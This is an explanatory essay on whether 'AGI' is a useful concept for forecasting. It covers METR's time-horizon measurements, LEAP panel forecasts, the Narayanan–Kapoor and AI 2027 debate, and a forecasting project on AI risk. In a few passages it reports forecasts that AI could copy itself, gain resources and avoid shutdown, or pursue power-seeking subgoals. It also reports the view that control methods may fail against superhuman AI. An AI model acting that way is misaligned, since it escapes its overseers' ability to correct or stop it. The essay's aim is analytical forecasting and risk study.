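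In 2020, Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI more exactly, as AI that could raise world economic growth from 2 or 3% a year to 20 or 30% if people used it everywhere it was worth using. At 25% a year, the economy would double in about three years, compared with 23 years at 3%. Statistical agencies measure actual growth, but they can't measure how fast an economy would grow if everyone used a technology that many companies haven't adopted.

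Toner also warns that some of the people who have thought most about this expect huge transformations that don't produce dramatic economic statistics. Toner therefore prefers other indicators, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. Such growth would be obvious, because within about four years people would be using more energy than reaches the Earth as sunlight, but it would be useless as an early warning.

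LEAP, the panel that gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, also forecasts how much AI will change society. It uses the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In spring 2026, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The last two figures add up to about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture.

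The examples help readers understand the levels, but two historians could easily disagree about whether AI in 2040 was more like electricity or agriculture. Effects also depend on laws and habits, so a forecaster has to predict those too. If one country bans AI doctors and another licenses them, AI with the same abilities will have different effects in each.

Dario Amodei defines "powerful AI" mostly by its abilities, though it is often grouped with transformative AI. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he avoids "AGI" because he finds the term imprecise and thinks it has too much science-fiction baggage. He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. It can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times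 as fast as a person. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

Observers could check how many copies of the model Amodei describes are running, how fast they work and how long their tasks are. But being "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most relevant fields is as open to interpretation as most definitions of AGI. Amodei's account is more useful than a date for AGI alone because he explains how the model's abilities would produce the effect. A critic can accept that the model will exist and still argue that clinical trials would slow the effect, a limit Amodei discusses.

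### Measuring tasks by how long people take

In the 2023 post *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed keeping the term AGI but attaching a length of time to it. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short passage and look up facts. A one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and diagnose patients, a one-day AGI would have to develop new apps, and a one-month AGI would have to carry out plans such as founding a company.

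Defining AGI by how long human experts are given to do the same tasks replaces one disputed threshold with a series of them, so forecasters can disagree about one-month AGI without also disagreeing about one-minute AGI. But every stage still requires AI to beat "most" experts at "most cognitive tasks". If AI can do a month of programming but can't do ten minutes of some other kind of work, people will disagree about which stage it has reached.

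METR avoids this problem by measuring a much narrower set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete in 50% of attempts. Task length is how long a skilled person takes, not how long the AI takes. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

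To estimate a horizon, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt each task, and combines the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI attempt each task, usually six times, and records how often it succeeds. Finally, it fits a curve that relates success to the length of the task:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

- p is the probability that the AI completes the task.
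- t is how long the task takes a person, here in minutes.
- α reflects how capable the AI is.
- β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer.

When p is 50%, the left side of the equation is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. An AI system with an α of 6 and a β of 0.6, for example, has a horizon of 2¹⁰ minutes, or about 17 hours. The same curve gives very different horizons for other success rates.

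| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17 hours |
| 80% | 3.4 hours |
| 95% | 34 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

An employer who can check the work and discard failures might care about the 17-hour figure, but one who needs nearly every task done correctly should plan around the five-minute figure. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them accurately.

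Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It also introduced harder tasks with checkable answers, on which the horizons of public models reached up to 27 hours. Horizons would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028 if they kept doubling every 3.6 months, or in mid-2030 at the older rate.

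Those forecasts would be hard to check, despite their apparent precision. To measure a one-year horizon in the usual way, METR would have to pay several people to spend a year on each task. Each task also has to be a single piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

Even shorter horizons can be hard to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that her median forecast in January 2026 for the longest horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours. In early March she called it much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its horizon might already have passed her forecast or still been far short of it. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably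 measure horizons above 16 hours. The 27-hour figure from November is close to Cotra's forecast, but it comes from different tasks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A forecast that horizons will double every four months is therefore easier to defend than a forecast that they will pass 100 hours in a given month.

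### What a longer time horizon implies

Horizons are easier to understand than scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index because they are measured in hours, but equal increases may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 older tasks was for AI. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily with length for tasks longer than today's.

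The measure also depends on a correlation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI. This correlation is strong overall for METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found it was weak for understanding videos and for a broad range of economically useful work. Simple tasks show how it could fail. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes but a calculator almost no time, and for decades computers couldn't recognize a friend's face, which a person does instantly.

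METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do everything a person can do in a working day, because the tasks come from a few fields and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The tasks are also closer to the work of a new hire than to that of someone who knows the project well. METR reports that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A thousandth of 27 hours is less than two minutes, so a forecaster can infer little from the horizon for software about the horizon for, say, event planning.

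METR's November update included tasks that require more judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart badly misrepresent ordinary work. Naam compared an extrapolation from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google had published about how their own staff use AI. The extrapolation put the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, as of September 2026, at 26.7 hours. OpenAI's internal estimate was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9 minutes, so the extrapolated figure was 133 times the first and 177 times the second.

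Some of that gap probably comes from the extrapolation rather than from METR's measurements. METR's own November figure was about 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon would be much shorter. Naam also considers the objection that some requests from staff are impossible. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to treat a horizon on well-defined tasks as a forecast of what AI can do in an office.

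Forecasts of time horizons are easier to check than forecasts of AGI, as long as METR keeps measuring the horizons on comparable tasks. Time horizons can be used to infer how AI will perform on other self-contained software work, but not in most jobs. They also don't establish when anyone should act. A company could decide to add safeguards when horizons reach a week, but it would need a separate reason for choosing a week over a day or a month.

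### Forecasts of many separate indicators

Forecasters can also avoid choosing a single measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, runs a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the panel as a way to find out what these groups believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects, and why. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers to questions about science and medicine from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

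Most of the questions don't mention AGI. Panelists have forecast how much of Americans' working time will involve help from AI, how much electricity AI will use, and how many adults will use AI companions. Aigazine lists some of the results.

| Indicator in the United States | Level when the panel was asked | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| Share of electricity used by AI | 1% | 7% |
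| Adults who use AI companions | – | 15% |

Different forecasts help different people. An electricity company can use the second row to plan power stations without deciding whether AI is intelligent. People with very different views of AI can also use the questions to find out whether they agree about the next few years, and if not, exactly where they disagree.

LEAP's question about AGI still has the usual difficulties. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI as LEAP defines it exists. The institute can resolve this question by asking them, but the forecast is then about the panel's opinion rather than about AI. The median expert put the chance at 80%, and the 2050 date applies only if it happens. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which AGI is more likely than not moves to about 2057. A footnote in the post announcing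 these results also gave a stricter definition, which required AI to outperform the best humans and not just the 90th percentile of professionals.

LEAP's early forecasts about capabilities look too cautious, though it is too early to judge its accuracy over long periods. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. When the survey opened on April 20, the best result was 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new model.

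The same experts gave 2030 as the year when AI would have an even chance of reaching eight hours at that success rate. Superforecasters gave 2028, and the public 2037. If the 80% horizon doubled only every seven months from May 2026, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

Experts surveyed by LEAP in 2025 also gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2030, according to Aigazine. By the end of 2026, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This doesn't prove that the 20% forecast was bad, but it is a surprise in the same direction as with the forecasts of time horizons.

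The Forecasting Research Institute has a longer record from a 2022 tournament, in which 169 people answered questions about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Nobody can score forecasts of AGI in this way until people agree that it has arrived.

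### Several goals for AI research

A similar argument for replacing AGI with many specific concepts comes from people who are concerned about research and not about forecasts. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AI researchers should stop using AGI as the aim that guides their whole field. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

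- People who use the same word wrongly assume that they agree about the goal.
- Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Money, fashion or luck determines which goals they pursue.
- Researchers rely on a tool being "general" to put off deciding what it is for.
- The people AI affects, and experts from other fields, have little say.

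One example is an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which reportedly stated that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check whether this definition had been met, and it mattered to the two companies because it was in a contract. But a forecaster would learn almost nothing else about the system from it, since a company could earn that much from advertising.

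Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field have more goals, make them more specific, and involve a wider group of people in choosing them. They acknowledge that a better definition of AGI might be enough, but they think the word has so much cultural significance that careful definitions won't stop people from projecting hopes and fears onto it. People also like AGI as a goal because it unites the field, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this conflicts with having many goals.

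Their argument only partly applies to forecasting. If AGI is a bad goal, researchers have a reason to do different work, but forecasters often need to predict things that nobody should want. Even if every university stopped aiming for AGI, governments would still need to know whether companies were about to build it. The advice to be specific does apply, because the false impression of agreement that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe affects forecasts as much as goals.

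### A change that affects everything at once

A list of indicators can be accurate item by item and still omit the most important possibility. In January 2020, forecasters could have made sensible separate predictions about air travel, school attendance, restaurant bookings and the price of oil. The word "pandemic" added the idea that all of them might change together for the same reason. People who talk about AGI often mean something like this. They expect AI to become able to do so many things that work, science and war all change at about the same time.

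Suppose a panel gives each of ten indicators a 20% chance of reaching an extreme value by 2030. If the indicators are independent, the chance that all ten reach extreme values is about one in ten million. If they all depend on whether AI automates its own research, that chance could be nearly 20%. The panel would publish the same ten forecasts in both cases, although a government should prepare very differently for each case.

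Forecasters can account for indicators that move together without using the word AGI, by asking what causes them to do so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP survey that took this approach. Some experts expect AI to cause an explosion in its own capabilities by improving AI research, and the survey included questions about that mechanism. The institute could also ask for conditional forecasts, such as how much electricity AI will use in 2030 if research speeds up threefold by 2028.

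LEAP has also asked about whole scenarios. In the "rapid progress" scenario, by 2030 AI would outperform people at software engineering and make major medical breakthroughs by itself, among other things. Such a scenario captures broad change, but uneven abilities are again a problem. AI might excel at software but make no breakthroughs in medicine, and panelists would then have to judge which scenario was closest to what had happened.

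LEAP's method of settling this question also led to a mistake. Panelists estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported those shares as probabilities. Aigazine accordingly put the odds of rapid progress at 23%. But someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Readers pointed out the difference in comments on the launch post, and the institute corrected its report.

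## What evidence would change either side's mind

Someone who doubts that AGI is useful to forecast may still believe that AI is advancing very fast. Toner, for example, would retire the word partly because it hinders preparation for extremely advanced AI. By contrast, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes AI progress as slow and incremental but treats AGI as an event that either will or won't have happened by a certain day.

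Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who helped write the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world within about a decade and think a strong form of AGI will be the turning point. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did, and deny that AGI is a turning point.

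Suppose AI meets five definitions of AGI, one each in 2027, 2028, 2031, 2036 and 2041. That would be very fast progress, but "the year AGI arrived" would mean little. If AI instead met all five between March and September 2070, progress would have been slow, but AGI would have been a useful thing to forecast.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence of fast progress, but they give little support to AGI as a forecasting concept. If anything, they count slightly against it, because the systems that found them still fall short of several definitions of AGI. In February 2026, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made a similar point about danger. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he thinks AI's uneven abilities may mean that AGI isn't the next big breakthrough, and that AI could already have dangerous capabilities.

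### Tests of the concept

People who think AGI is a useful concept for forecasting and people who doubt it should expect different results on at least five tests. Participants in the debate have proposed two of these tests, and the other three are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Doubters should expect | Defenders should expect | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does AI meet the rival definitions? | Years apart | Within months of one another | Inferred |
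| Do general scores predict results on unusual tasks? | Poorly | Well | Proposed |
| Do weak spots close without targeted training? | Rarely | Usually | Inferred |
| Does anything change abruptly at a threshold? | No, or not at AGI | Yes | Proposed |
| Do AGI forecasts do worse than specific ones? | Yes | No | Inferred |

The test of rival definitions is based on Toner's prediction that there could be big gaps between the dates when AI meets them. Toner doesn't say how big the gaps would be, so anyone running the test would have to choose the definitions now, decide how wide a gap would count against the concept, and appoint judges to record when AI meets each definition. The two Metaculus questions could serve as a small version of the test because their criteria are already public.

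So far the evidence favours the doubters, since some people think AI met their definition of AGI four years ago and others think it still hasn't met theirs. Defenders can answer that the loosest definitions were never serious, and that AI might still meet the demanding ones within a few years of each other. This could happen if AI sped up research. If progress became ten times as fast, a gap of ten years at today's pace would shrink to one. Defenders would then be right that it makes sense to forecast a date for AGI, even if the definitions describe different abilities, as doubters say.

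### Unusual tasks and stubborn weaknesses

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI proposed testing models on unusual tasks, using a benchmark they hadn't seen in training. The results could show that the models' abilities are narrow or general, and the history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, whereas early language models, trained only to predict text from the web, outperformed specialized programs at many language tasks.

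The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a mild version of the test, in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to familiar maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, and someone who wrongly subtracts the small kiwis gets 185. In 2025, the researchers found that every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. Those models are now out of date, but the method is good because it compares the same skill in familiar and unfamiliar settings.

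A fuller version of the experiment could use 20 secret tests on unusual subjects. Forecasters would predict each model's results from its general score, and the organizers would publish all the tests and results, including tests on which models scored well. Existing factor studies can't replace this experiment because they use benchmarks that developers know about. If general scores predicted the secret results well, defenders of the concepts would have good evidence that an AI system's success at some tasks helps predict its performance on others. They would still need separate evidence to say where human level is.

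Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious. As stated, this prediction is almost impossible to refute, because anyone who tries enough tasks will find a failure. It becomes testable if researchers record how often each generation of models fails, and on which tasks.

Researchers could collect 200 ordinary tasks that today's best models can't do, publish half and keep the rest secret. If the next models solved 80 of the published tasks and 75 of the secret ones, the models would be overcoming their weaknesses through general improvement. If they solved 80 of the published tasks but only 15 of the secret ones, developers would probably have trained them on tasks like the published ones. The secret tasks would have to involve different skills from the published ones, or training for the published tasks would also help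 with the secret ones.

A drop in the total number of model weaknesses wouldn't settle the question, because doubters also expect that to happen as developers add training data. Burnham quotes Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by putting "an insane number of things in distribution", meaning training models on examples of almost everything.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AGI is not a milestone

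In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company's announcement that it has built AGI should not change anyone's plans. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded and it affected the world immediately. They think neither will be true of AGI.

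Some critics of the term argue that nobody will be able to observe the moment AGI arrives, because each kind of definition has a different problem. If AGI means outperforming people at most valuable work, whether a system qualifies depends on the world as well as on the system. For instance, an AI system couldn't do a medical researcher's job unless people let it run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test could show whether it met the definition. If AGI means thinking as people do, researchers would have to look inside the system, which is hard. If it means passing certain tests, developers will build systems that pass them without being useful.

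Narayanan and Kapoor expect no immediate effect from AGI because companies have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganize work before they benefit from a new technology. This took decades with electricity and computers. They also separate capability, the ability to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the world. They see no level of capability at which control suddenly becomes impossible, because people choose how much power to give an AI system.

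AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland also expect most ways of controlling AI to fail as it becomes increasingly superhuman, unless developers have first given it the right goals. If so, people may not be able to enforce their choices about how much power AI has.

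A declaration of AGI would also have mattered to at least one company. Under OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI* reports that the companies replaced this clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. The change supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position better than their original claim did, because two companies with a great deal of money at stake chose to rely on a date rather than a definition of AGI.

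### Automated research as a threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and they want early warning systems for it. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it, so AI could meet such a definition while still being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

The *AI 2027* team expects AI to improve continuously and then much faster once it fully automates AI research. A simple model shows how a gradual increase in ability could have such an abrupt effect. If AI does a share p of the research in almost no time, and people do the rest at their old speed, then:

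speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

Automating half of the work makes it twice as fast, automating 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and 99% makes it 100 times as fast, so most of the acceleration comes from the last few per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some steps in research, such as collecting real-world data, to be hard to automate. They also mention limits on computing power and researchers' tendency to pursue the same popular ideas. If such obstacles account for a fifth of research time, speeding up everything else can make research at most five times as fast.

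The key evidence will be what slows AI research once AI does nearly all the programming and experimental design. If companies are still waiting for data and computing power, and progress has levelled off at a few times its old speed, that favours Narayanan and Kapoor. If each further step in automation speeds up progress more than the last, that favours *AI 2027*. METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed doesn't favour either side, because both expect some acceleration.

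A sharp acceleration in AI progress would show that a threshold mattered, but the threshold would be automated AI research. Defenders of "AGI" could count this as evidence for the concept only if the system that automated the research could also do most other things that people do.

### Comparing forecasts of AGI with forecasts of tasks

Toner's advice to name specific milestones could be tested by asking the same forecasters to predict whether AGI, and each achievement on a list, will have arrived by a set date. Two panels of judges would later decide separately what had happened. Those who doubt that AGI is a useful concept should expect the panels to disagree more often about AGI than about the listed achievements. Defenders of the concept should expect the panels to agree about AGI, and the AGI forecasts to help people prepare for changes that nobody had thought to list.

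Specific forecasts can be badly wrong too. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Because the forecasts were specific, everyone could see within three years that both groups were wrong and that the experts had been closer.

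The post about January 1, 2030, shows how this kind of check can fail for an AGI forecast. It gave leading models' poor scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests as one reason for doubt. The best models now score above 95% on both, but this hasn't made it any clearer whether the forecast is right, and people will probably still disagree about what counts as AGI when the date arrives.

Toner has also predicted that in ten years it will very likely seem outdated to talk about when we'll build AGI. If people in 2036 still find that question useful for making plans, that will be evidence against the prediction.

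### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results of a project the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The project brought together people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

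For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas.

Neither the skeptics nor the concerned group changed their views much. The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously, not because of the skeptics' arguments. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why views changed so little, since each group could summarize the other's case well.

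The groups also disagreed about many nearer events. The table gives median forecasts for some of the widest gaps.

| Event | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment, by 2030 | 80% | 10% |
| At least four peer-reviewed papers show AI models pursuing subgoals useful for almost any aim, such as gaining resources, by 2030 | 65% | 14% |
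| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, by 2030 | 25% | 1% |

The two groups disagreed widely about required testing and about subgoals, but learning the answers would not have changed the typical forecast of catastrophe in either group. The best crux was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even so, the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the disagreement, or roughly one percentage point, mostly because the concerned group would become less worried if evaluators found no such ability.

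Progress in mathematics was a poor crux too. The median concerned participant would forecast a 20% chance of catastrophe if AI solved novel maths problems by 2030 and about 24% if it didn't, and the skeptics would barely change their forecasts. The participants were only imagining such results, so they may have reacted differently to the real proofs of 2026.

Both groups expected something close to AGI. Skeptics gave a median 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that "powerful AI" would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Yet the skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Some skeptics thought that the remaining tasks would keep people important for a long time, or that AI would lack physical abilities.

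People who agreed that powerful AI was coming by 2100 drew very different conclusions about what would follow, which supports the doubters on projectibility. The evidence is modest because there were only 22 participants, the organizers chose them for their disagreement, and two people who both expect powerful AI by 2100 may differ by 50 years on when it will arrive.

### The joint statement of November 2025

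Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland later looked for common ground with Narayanan and Kapoor, who had explained in a guide to their own view why a middle position between the two camps is hard to find. But at a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought the five together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk.

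Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, things won't be normal at all. Strong AGI here means AI that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. It could do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply.

Defenders can fairly say that a defined version of AGI helped these opponents state what they agreed on. But much of the agreement follows from the definition, because a system that adapts at least as well as top humans could also take over any new tasks people moved to. The hard question is whether AI will acquire all these abilities at about the same time. The *AI 2027* team allows that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI.

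The five also thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected strong AGI to arrive after the start of 2029, though for the *AI 2027* team this was a close call. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

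Some of these predictions already look too cautious. Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 with the more generous software. The five also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the proofs of 2026 unless mathematics doesn't count as science. Because both sides made the same prediction, its failure shows that AI advanced faster than they expected, but not which side is right about AGI.

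The two sides disagree about what high benchmark scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could beat people at benchmark programming tasks without being able to replace software engineers, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team also sees a gap between benchmarks and real work but thinks it is smaller, and treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research. The team expects AI to overcome failures like the botched flight booking plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer.

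The statement quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as acknowledging that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The *AI 2027* team gave no similar condition, but its argument implies one. If AI did virtually all AI research for a year or two and progress hardly accelerated, the team would have to give up its main reason for expecting a sudden change. Both sides said they were still working together on measurements that would show in advance which future was coming.
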